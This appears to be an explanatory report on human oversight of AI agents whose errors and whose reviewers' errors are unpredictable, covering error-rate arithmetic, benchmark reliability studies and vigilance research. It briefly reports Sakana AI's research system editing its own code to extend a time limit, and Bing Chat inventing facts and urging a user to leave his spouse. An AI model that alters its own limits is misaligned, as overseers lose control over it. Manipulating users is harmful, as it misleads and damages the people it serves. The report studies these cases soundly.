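# Human oversight of AI systems when both people and models make unpredictable errors

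## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Human oversight of AI is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a lung scan and an office worker whose AI agent asks permission before it deletes a file. In this report, an agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or issuing refunds, as well as producing text. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the practice is both very old and very new. Researchers have studied people supervising automation in cockpits and nuclear plants for decades. Software that plans and acts over many steps is newer, as are laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

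The usual reason for putting a person there is that the model makes mistakes. But the person makes mistakes as well, and nobody can say in advance which cases either of them will get wrong. Both are probabilistic systems, meaning that a rate can describe their failures but nothing predicts them case by case. An argument about how to build oversight follows from this:

1. Nobody can foresee which of a model's outputs or actions will be wrong.
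2. Nobody can foresee which of those errors a human reviewer will miss, or which correct outputs the reviewer will spoil.
3. A check that fails in this way cannot vouch for any single case. It can only lower the share of errors that get through.
4. Several checks can lower that share further, provided they do not all miss the same cases.
5. Some errors will still pass every check.
6. Safety therefore has to come from how an organisation combines its checks, and from limits on the harm an error can do once all of them have missed it.

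A guardrail is any such limit or check, human or automated, such as a reviewer or a spending cap. The argument does not require the person and the model to be equally unreliable, or unreliable in the same way. It works better if they differ, because a reviewer who makes mistakes on the same cases as the model adds little. The fourth premise therefore needs the most scrutiny.

The second premise gets less attention than the first, though it came up repeatedly in four workshop sessions that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held in June and July 2024. The proceedings are *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). In a trade-press account, TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*, the reporter summarized the point without naming a speaker, writing that humans "can be unpredictable, harbor uncertain motivations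 and overestimate their skills". The nearest remark in the proceedings is milder. In the chapter on the last session, *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), Diana Burley of American University said that human actions are difficult to predict, but that lessons from earlier technologies let people anticipate the risks.

Other speakers described more specific ways a human check can fail. In the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University described people who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. David Bates of Harvard feared that people will watch AI less closely as its accuracy improves. In the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that users see little of how a system works and need training to know when to override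 it. These are the opinions of invited experts, not measurements. Still, Burley's remark is broadly right. People can anticipate a risk without being able to predict a particular action, but they need numbers to do so.

### Putting numbers on a check

In an invented example, a shop's AI agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month, of which 200 are not owed. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that contain a real error before any check, is 2%. A clerk reviews every proposal. Her *catch rate*, the share of real errors she stops, is 75%, so she stops 150 and lets 50 through. She also raises *false alarms*, which are correct outputs or safe actions that a check flags or blocks. She flags 5% of the 9,800 valid refunds, or 490. She clears most of these on a second look but refuses one in ten, so 49 customers do not get money they are owed.

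The *residual error rate* is the share of cases still wrong after every check, including errors the checks introduced. Here it is 50 plus 49 out of 10,000, just under 1%. In general, if the clerk puts right every error she catches,

residual error rate = b(1 − c) + (1 − b) × f × w

where b is the base rate, c the catch rate, f the share of correct cases she flags, and w the share of those false alarms that end in a wrong decision.

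The second half of that sum is easy to forget, and it does not shrink when the model improves. Suppose the agent becomes ten times better, so that only 20 refunds in 10,000 are wrong. The same clerk, with the same habits, now misses 5 errors and creates about 50. The shop would have had 20 errors without her and has 55 with her. (It might keep her anyway. A customer who is refused can complain, whereas money paid to a fraudster is probably gone, so counting errors is not the same as counting harm.)

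These rates also depend on what counts as an error. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed the test. The lead researcher called it numerically right but methodologically wrong. Anyone measuring the base rate must first decide whether to count a run like this as an error.

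### Two senses of "unpredictable"

The shop can design its refund process to handle errors it can't predict individually, because it knows roughly how many to expect. If it caps every refund at $200, the 50 bad refunds the clerk misses in an average month cost it at most $10,000. If that is too much, it can lower the cap or hire a second reviewer, and estimate beforehand how much either would save.

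Now the shop starts selling goods whose return rules the agent has never handled. The error rate on these might be 1% or 40%, and nobody has measured it. On 10,000 such refunds, a clerk who catches 75% of errors would miss between 25 and 1,000. The 75% can't be relied on either, because it was measured on the old goods. Even the error rate is unpredictable here, so nobody can show that one clerk, or even ten, would be enough.

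The only figure that still holds is the cap's $2 million limit on the total cost of 10,000 refunds, which applies whatever the error rate and however badly the clerk does. This limit is crude, but it explains why the argument's conclusion mentions limits on harm as well as checks. The only other option is to measure the error rate by having someone work out the right answers for a sample of the new refunds and compare them with the decisions made.

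Organisations that use agents are more likely to face the harder situation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures in advance, and thoroughly testing behaviour over many steps costs more than most organisations can afford. A rate can also become outdated. Gaube, Langer and colleagues list among the risks of deployment in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that a model's performance can degrade over time.

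### What oversight is for

The framework of Gaube and colleagues grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer and Dachselt call it the seminar's main outcome in the official report. The group, which included lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists, defined human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an AI system is used for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They succeed to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm.

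In the Dagstuhl definition, "deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not providing oversight. "Sufficiently" implies that some risk will remain. Mitchell and colleagues define oversight more loosely as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. An approval button would qualify as such a mechanism, but under the Dagstuhl definition its value depends only on how much harm people prevent by using it.

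Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. This requires the person to have followed the situation closely enough to take control safely.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The catch rate measures the first half of this.
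- Synergy: people intervene on wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where person and model together do better than either would alone.

The last two can differ widely, as the example of the clerk facing the improved agent shows. Her catch rate has not changed, so she is as good at error detection as before, but the shop makes more mistakes with her than without her.

### Where the person stands

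Oversight also varies by when the person acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual arrangements. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. This gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and when there are too many actions to review, the person starts approving them without checking. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, which keeps the work moving but depends on attention that fades over time. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate, which scales well but means the person learns of harm to any individual late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes. The shop might check monthly totals for everything, monitor actions as they happen for anything unusual, and require a signature only above a certain sum.

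The difference between approving and monitoring is sharper than it looks. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define it by cause and effect. Someone in the loop is part of what produces the decision, and without them there is no output at all. Someone on the loop stands outside a process that would finish without them, but can prevent, modify or override what it produces. A practical test is to ask what happens when the clerk falls asleep. If she approves each refund, no refunds go out. If she monitors, all of them do, including the bad ones. Inattention is costly either way, but only in the second arrangement does it let errors through by itself. (A clerk who approves while half asleep is another matter, and perhaps the more common one.)

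*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same causal scheme but classes periodic aggregate review as delayed monitoring rather than as a separate kind, because the reviewer can still correct the system later. The delay may not matter much to a shop that can recover a mistaken refund, but if the shop can't, a review at the end of the month can only prevent losses in later months.

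A person's position also determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's general plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. The phrase "a human in the loop" does not specify the person's position or what they can see.

### Four positions

People who accept that both the model and the reviewer make mistakes still disagree about what to do. Four positions are worth testing against evidence, though few writers hold any of them without qualification.

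The most familiar argument for human oversight is that people are the last safeguard. Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that we should sometimes think of humans as the last line of defence, and Gaube and colleagues report that many fields increasingly regard oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard. Companies offer the same reassurance. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", a line that Passi and Singh quote with some scepticism. Laux noted that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human is not effective, a condition the advertising leaves out.

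The opposing view is that required human review gives false assurance. According to TechTarget, Givens said at the workshops that the human in the loop "cannot become a fig leaf" that stops accountability for the design of the tool. Passi and Singh argue that intervention is meaningful only when the user also knows enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it, and that builders tend to supply the pause button and neglect the rest. Mitchell and colleagues add approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less after approving many similar ones. None of these critics wants to remove the person, and Passi and Singh think human oversight will always be necessary for agents. Showing that a *requirement* for review does harm would take evidence that reviewers catch few errors and that everyone else is less careful because the reviewers are there.

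A third camp wants automated review to replace routine human approval, mainly because of the volume of material to review. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents were asked which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, so auditing the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture, speaking alongside Laux, said that overseeing hundreds of systems has to involve AI, and described an insurer that uses independent AI systems to help its staff understand what its other AI systems are doing. Laux agreed that agents work too fast for unaided people, but he likened the result to a hall of mirrors. The tools Shah described inform human overseers but don't replace their approval. The case for replacing that approval depends on whether an automated reviewer misses different errors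 from the agent it reviews.

The last position is that fixed rules should replace probabilistic parts wherever they can. Its closest support in Passi and Singh is what they call configuration, in which the user limits the folders and services the agent can reach, or sets a budget for computing time, before a run starts. Such boundaries can eliminate specific failures, as the $200 cap does, and fatigue does not affect them. But a rule covers only what somebody thought to forbid, and it works only if the agent cannot alter it. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and gave its experiments a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The shop's cap likewise depends on the payment system that enforces it.

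## Why can't a model's errors be predicted one by one?

The shop knows roughly how many of its agent's refunds will be wrong, but not which ones. This is partly due to chance, since the agent can get the same request right one day and wrong the next. But removing the randomness would help less than one might expect.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "approved" a probability of 70% and "declined" 30%, it will decline the customer in about three runs out of ten. Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities, so one unlucky pick can change everything after it.

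A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request should always produce the same text, but in practice it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 test in which the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

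The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding the 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the chips divide up long sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks first. The reply a user gets therefore depends on how busy the service is, which the user can neither see nor control.

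When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new calculations were slower, and a job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning.

(Queens is part of New York City, so both birthplaces are correct. The experiment measured variation, and variation is not the same thing as error.)

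### Why a repeatable model would still surprise people

If the shop pays for the slower, exactly repeatable version, an engineer can replay a bad refund, see the same mistake and confirm that a fix works. Once the shop has tested a request, the result holds until somebody changes the model or its instructions.

A repeatable model makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, but nobody has a list of the inputs it gets wrong, and customers seldom send the same message twice. In general, the only way to find out what the model will do with a new message is to run the model on it. Somebody then has to work out the right answer to know whether the output is correct, and the shop bought the agent to avoid doing that 10,000 times a month.

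This would matter less if similar requests reliably led to similar results, because a few hundred tests could then stand in for thousands of requests like them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested this by having another model write five paraphrases of each task. They divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means that rewording did not reduce accuracy. The results page on the team's testing platform, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Princeton HAL, *Benchmark*), shows ratios from 0.66 to 1.00 across 15 agents on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning.

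The agent with the best overall reliability on that page had a ratio of 0.77, so it lost almost a quarter of its accuracy when the same questions were reworded. It lost about 1% when the researchers made its tools fail at random, though most people would find a failed tool more disruptive than a reworded question.

The ratio may also understate how hard it is to predict individual errors. It compares totals, so an agent that fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail gets a perfect 1, although 20 outcomes have changed. However, most recent models lost little accuracy on customer-service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of valid actions limits the damage a misreading can do in such tasks. A refund agent's work is probably closer to these tasks than to open-ended web research.

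### How errors build up over a long task

Agents work in many steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

Neither assumption in that calculation is safe. The calculation is too pessimistic in that agents can recover from some mishaps. When Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of one in five, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy by retrying or finding another way. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because steps are not independent. An agent that misreads a question may choose the wrong search, and every later step then builds on the results.

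Microsoft had a similar problem in early 2023 with its Bing Chat preview. In long conversations the chatbot invented facts and stuck to them after users corrected it, and in one widely published transcript it tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse. Microsoft capped the length of conversations because long ones went wrong more often. It could do this without predicting which conversations would go wrong.

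Good measurements of this build-up are scarce. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026) uses tests of ten models on long tasks to argue that evaluators should report reliability alongside capability. Rabanser and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly last minutes, and they list how errors grow over hours or days as an open question. The 99% example shows that the risk rises as tasks get longer, but it doesn't give an estimate for any particular agent.

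Long runs of the same task differ in their steps as well as their results. The Princeton team found that agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. A supervisor who has watched an agent check a customer's identity before opening an account can't assume it will use the same order next time.

### What happens when agents repeat the same task

Most tests of agents report only the share of tasks solved in a single run. To find out what this measure misses, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier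 audit had found mistakes in them.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, don't have that setting, so they ran at the providers' defaults.

The team's measure of outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs in which the agent solved a given task:

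outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1. A task that it solves half the time scores 0.

An ordinary test that runs each task once can't distinguish between two agents that are both 80% accurate, even if one is far more consistent. One agent might have an 80% chance of solving each task, which gives it a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of solving a given task five times in a row. The other might always solve the same 80% of tasks and never solve the rest, which gives it a consistency of 1.

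Only the second agent can be restricted to the tasks it does well. If the shop's agent always mishandles gift-card refunds and nothing else, the shop can send those refunds to the clerk and let the agent handle the rest. If the 200 errors can fall anywhere, the clerk has to check all 10,000 refunds to find them. But restricting the agent works only if the shop can recognise the bad group before the agent acts, and the consistency score doesn't measure that. A high score means that failures recur on the same tasks, but it may still be unclear what those tasks have in common or whether a new request is one of them.

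Five runs is also a small sample. An agent with an 80% chance of success will sometimes succeed all five times by luck, so its measured consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Even an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would average 0.2. The published scores therefore somewhat overstate the consistency of inconsistent agents.

According to Princeton HAL, agents' consistency scores on GAIA range from 0.58 to 0.84. A task whose outcome changed at least once in five runs scores no more than 0.36, so an overall score of 0.84 implies that roughly a sixth to a quarter of the tasks had varying outcomes. At 0.58, the figure is roughly 44% to 66%. The four agents that scored 0.84 included both the most accurate agent overall, at 79.2%, and the least accurate, at 12.9%, which was consistent mainly because it repeatedly failed the same questions.

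Rabanser and colleagues call these results low and stress that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The same data also show that the failures are far from evenly spread across tasks. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 79.5% of the airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.83. If its failures had been spread evenly over all the tasks, its consistency would have been roughly 0.5. On GAIA its consistency was 0.60, where an even spread would have given about 0.25. GPT-5.5 falls between the two imaginary agents, and closer to the manageable one on the structured tasks.

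### Whether stated confidence gives a warning

A supervisor wouldn't need to predict errors if the agent flagged its own. After each task, the Princeton team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and judged the ratings in two ways.

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. Its score is 1 minus the average gap between them, so 0.88 means stated confidence was off by 12 percentage points on average. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Its score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

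Predicting errors one by one requires discrimination, and the shop's agent could be perfectly calibrated without it. This would happen if the agent gave every refund 98% confidence and 98% of its refunds were right. Because the confidence would be the same for every refund, it wouldn't help anyone find the 200 wrong ones.

The GAIA results page omits the agents' names, but readers can identify GPT-5.5 by its scores using the model's summary page, Princeton HAL's *Agent*.

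| GAIA score | Range across 15 agents | Most accurate agent | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% to 79.2% | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 to 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 to 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did especially well, but discrimination on GAIA has not improved. The most accurate agent had the lowest discrimination score there, perhaps partly because an agent that no longer makes easy mistakes may fail mostly on tasks where nothing in its own record looks wrong. This is a guess, and one agent isn't enough to establish it.

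Suppose the clerk checks the 10,000 refunds in order, starting with those the model is least confident about. With a discrimination of 0.80, a bad refund would have, on average, about 1,960 valid ones ahead of it. At 0.57 it would have about 4,200, and in a random order 4,900. Even with the best score in the table, she could sort her work usefully but couldn't identify which refunds are wrong.

The study's findings for τ-bench are less clear. The main text reports that discrimination has generally improved, but the captions to the detailed plots describe all the agents as severely overconfident, and most agents' confidence as unrelated to whether they were correct. GPT-5.5's scores of 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination fit the main text better. With only 26 tasks, a few unusual ones can change a score considerably. Faulty answer keys also affect the scores, because an agent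 that is right and confident looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Calibration showed the clearest improvement when the team dropped the 24 faulty tasks.

These scores cover only the agent's self-reported confidence. Researchers can sometimes predict failures better by training a separate predictor or examining a model's internal probabilities, but Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reports because customers of commercial models generally can't use those methods or would find them costly. The study used one agent design per benchmark, and others might behave differently. The score of 0.80 is therefore a fair indication of how well a shop could have predicted errors by asking the agent in the spring of 2026, but not a limit on how predictable errors could become.

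### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

The two imaginary agents, each wrong a fifth of the time, differ in a way that statisticians describe with the terms *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the consistent part of an error, meaning the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask how AI systems fail:

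error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent with an 80% chance on every task has an average of 0.8, which falls short of the target by 0.2. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Together they make 0.20, which is its failure rate, and variance accounts for 80% of it. The agent that always fails the same fifth of tasks has the same total error but no variance, so its error-incoherence is zero. (Hägele and colleagues used a squared-error measure like this for coding tasks and a related one, based on probabilities, for multiple-choice questions.)

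The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repair and attitudes relevant to AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Harder questions probably produce both longer reasoning and more scattered errors, so the team also compared the longer and shorter halves of the runs on each science question or software task. Variance still made up a much larger share of the error in the longer runs, so difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. But long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause scattered errors, since allowing models a larger reasoning budget reduced that share. Some runs may become long because they have already gone wrong. Even so, an unusually long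 run is a poor sign of a wrong answer, because the longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate in these tests.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Critics have attacked the definition of error-incoherence because it measures variance as a share of error, and that share can rise even as the variance falls. Suppose an agent improves from a 50% chance of success on every task to a 90% chance. Its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its variance from 0.25 to 0.09, but variance now makes up 90% of the error instead of 50%, so the agent counts as more "incoherent". Its consistency on the Princeton formula, which is closer to what most people would mean by the word, rises from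 0 to 0.64. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question would have no error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues say that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence, but a reader who sees only the label could easily miss this.

The other main objection is to their inference that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics answer that a model which keeps choosing the same wrong option in a science test probably lacks some knowledge, and that the error is little evidence of its goals. That objection seems right, because test mistakes are weak evidence about what a far more capable system would pursue.

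The narrower result is the useful one for human oversight, and it holds despite both objections. When two sets of runs are about equally accurate but the errors in one are more scattered, the larger share of scattered errors can't be due merely to a fall in total errors. On long tasks, a larger share of errors will not recur in the same way, so a supervisor will learn less about the next failure from reviewing past ones.

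Repeating a task can remove many scattered errors. If the agent with an 80% chance on every task answers each question five times and the shop takes the majority answer, it will be right 94% of the time, provided the runs err independently. The agent that always fails the same fifth stays at 80% however many times it runs. Hägele and colleagues likewise found that combining several samples reduced error-incoherence. But the shop has to compare the answers before the agent acts, because another run can't undo a refund already paid or a file already deleted.

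### Do AI mistakes come without warning?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different Than Human Mistakes* (2025) that AI mistakes lack the clustering and warning signs of human ones. A supervisor who learns where a new employee is weak can check that kind of work more closely. This strategy would not work for AI if its errors really fell anywhere and were stated as confidently as its correct answers.

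The Princeton results contradict the first half of this, at least in its strict form. GPT-5.5 failed repeatedly on particular tasks far more often than it would have if its failures were spread evenly across tasks. All the models did worse on GAIA's harder questions. On τ-bench, every model's most common rule violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund, though another AI model did the judging. A shop could therefore check amounts with ordinary software.

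Still, researchers found these clusters by running the same tasks many times and marking the results. Some of the weak spots are where a supervisor used to managing people wouldn't look, as with the agent that coped with broken tools but had trouble with paraphrases. A manager's sense of which work is difficult is therefore an unreliable guide to where an agent will fail, and the shop would have to test its agent on its own refunds.

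Schneier and Sanders are closer to right about warning signs. On GAIA, stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than chance for all 15 agents, but it did so least well for the most accurate agent. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because a supervisor can know how many errors to expect in a batch without knowing which answers are wrong. It is harder to compare the agents with people, since Rabanser and colleagues didn't ask human workers to repeat the same tasks five times and rate their own confidence.

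## Why can't a person's errors be predicted one by one?

The Princeton team didn't ask people to repeat a task. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024), a psychology study, did so with a simple task, to test whether someone who misses a target once will miss the same one again. Volunteers looked at screens of scattered letters and reported whether there was a T among the Ls. Every screen appeared twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. People usually miss 5–10% of the Ts in tasks like this, although every letter is in plain view.

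Suppose a volunteer misses 10% of the Ts each time she views the same set of screens. If chance alone decides which ones, she will miss 1% of them both times (0.1 × 0.1). If she always misses the T on certain screens, she will miss the same 10% both times. With white letters on a plain grey background, the results almost exactly matched the first prediction, so nothing about a screen predicted whether a volunteer would miss its T. The researchers then put letters of varying faintness on a mottled background, meant to resemble a mammogram, and the results fell between the two predictions. People missed some of the faint Ts fairly reliably and missed others at random.

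In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) traced the repeated misses to the faint letter rather than to the clutter around it. When a display held one clear T and one faint T, people missed a T on both showings 17.8% of the time, compared with 4.8% when both Ts were clear. They usually missed the same T both times.

People make both recurring and scattered errors, as AI agents do. A manager might learn that a clerk has trouble with faded receipts and still not know which clear ones she will get wrong.

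In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use that word for unwanted variation in judgement. The term covers one person judging the same case differently on different occasions, and different people disagreeing about it. In a mammography study described below, six radiologists read mammograms of 15 cancers that their practice had earlier missed. All six found the same seven, but they were split over the other eight. Two clerks who each catch 75% of errors may likewise miss different refunds.

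### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, separates failures of execution, which include slips and lapses, from failures of planning, which he calls mistakes. A clerk handling refunds makes a slip if she means to press "decline" but presses "approve". She has a lapse if she means to check the delivery date but forgets after a phone call. If she approves a refund on day 45 because she thinks customers have 60 days to return goods when they have 30, she makes a mistake, even though she did what she intended.

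Each type needs a different remedy. An "Are you sure?" prompt may stop a slip, but it probably won't help a clerk who has the return period wrong, because the clerk is sure. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, partly because it isn't always obvious what the right plan would have been.

Mistakes are also the easiest of the three to predict once somebody knows about them. The clerk will wrongly approve every refund between day 31 and day 60 until someone corrects her, but her slips have no such pattern. Reason thought organisations could moderate human fallibility but never eliminate it.

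### Watching for something that seldom happens

Monitoring an automated system involves several conditions that make slips and lapses more likely. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double steps. They began to miss more of them within the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for much longer than half an hour when very little happens. She found a weakness in each remedy she considered. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

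This mainly affects a person on the loop, who watches and waits. A clerk who must approve each refund has a decision to make each time and can take as long as she likes. Her problem is that nearly all the refunds are fine.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search artificial images somewhat like those on a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

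The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory. Suppose the clerk judges how suspicious each refund looks on a scale where valid refunds average 0 and bad ones average 2.3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she flags everything above 1.64, she flags 5% of the valid refunds and catches about 75% of the bad ones, as in the original example. If she raises the threshold to 2.3, she flags only 1% of the valid refunds but catches only half of the bad ones. Raising the threshold changes her *criterion*, the amount of suspicion she needs before she acts, but not her *sensitivity*, the distance between the two averages.

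Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare but showed no reliable loss of sensitivity. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

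The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Few reviewers at work get that kind of feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen their idea of what counts as a target and start flagging borderline cases. A manager who knows that errors have become rarer can't be certain whether a particular clerk will become more or less likely to flag a case.

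### How much of this is haste?

Some misses of rare targets are slips, in which people see the target but have already pressed the key for "no target". In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit and other objects. When only 2% of the displays contained a tool, the ten people who couldn't take back an answer missed 31% of the tools. The other ten had a key that let them correct their previous answer, and using it cut their misses from 27% to 10%.

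An undo button might therefore help a hurried clerk more than a reminder to concentrate. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants spent less than three seconds on each display, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray, so hasty keypresses are a poor explanation for what radiologists miss. With ten people in each group, the experiment was also too small to show that rarity had no effect once people could correct themselves. Even with the correction key, participants missed 4% of tools when half the displays had one and 10% when few did.

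The best evidence from real work is in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, so half the mammograms showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers.

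Rarity wasn't the only difference between the sessions, because in the second the radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on them. That would probably make them less careful, if anything, but the design can't rule out causes other than rarity. The 30% also isn't the hospital's true miss rate, since the researchers chose the cases.

The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. When the effect does appear, it is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also produced more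 false alarms. Willpower probably won't remove the effect, because people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

An overall base rate can also hide some errors that are much rarer than others. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed about 200 million trials from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players paid least attention to the items that almost never appeared, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The shop's clerk might stay alert to wrong amounts, which she sees every day, but overlook a refund going to the wrong account, which she has seen only twice.

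### What the machine's answer does to the reviewer

Unlike the people in those letter searches, a clerk who reviews an agent's refund starts with a proposed answer, which is usually right.

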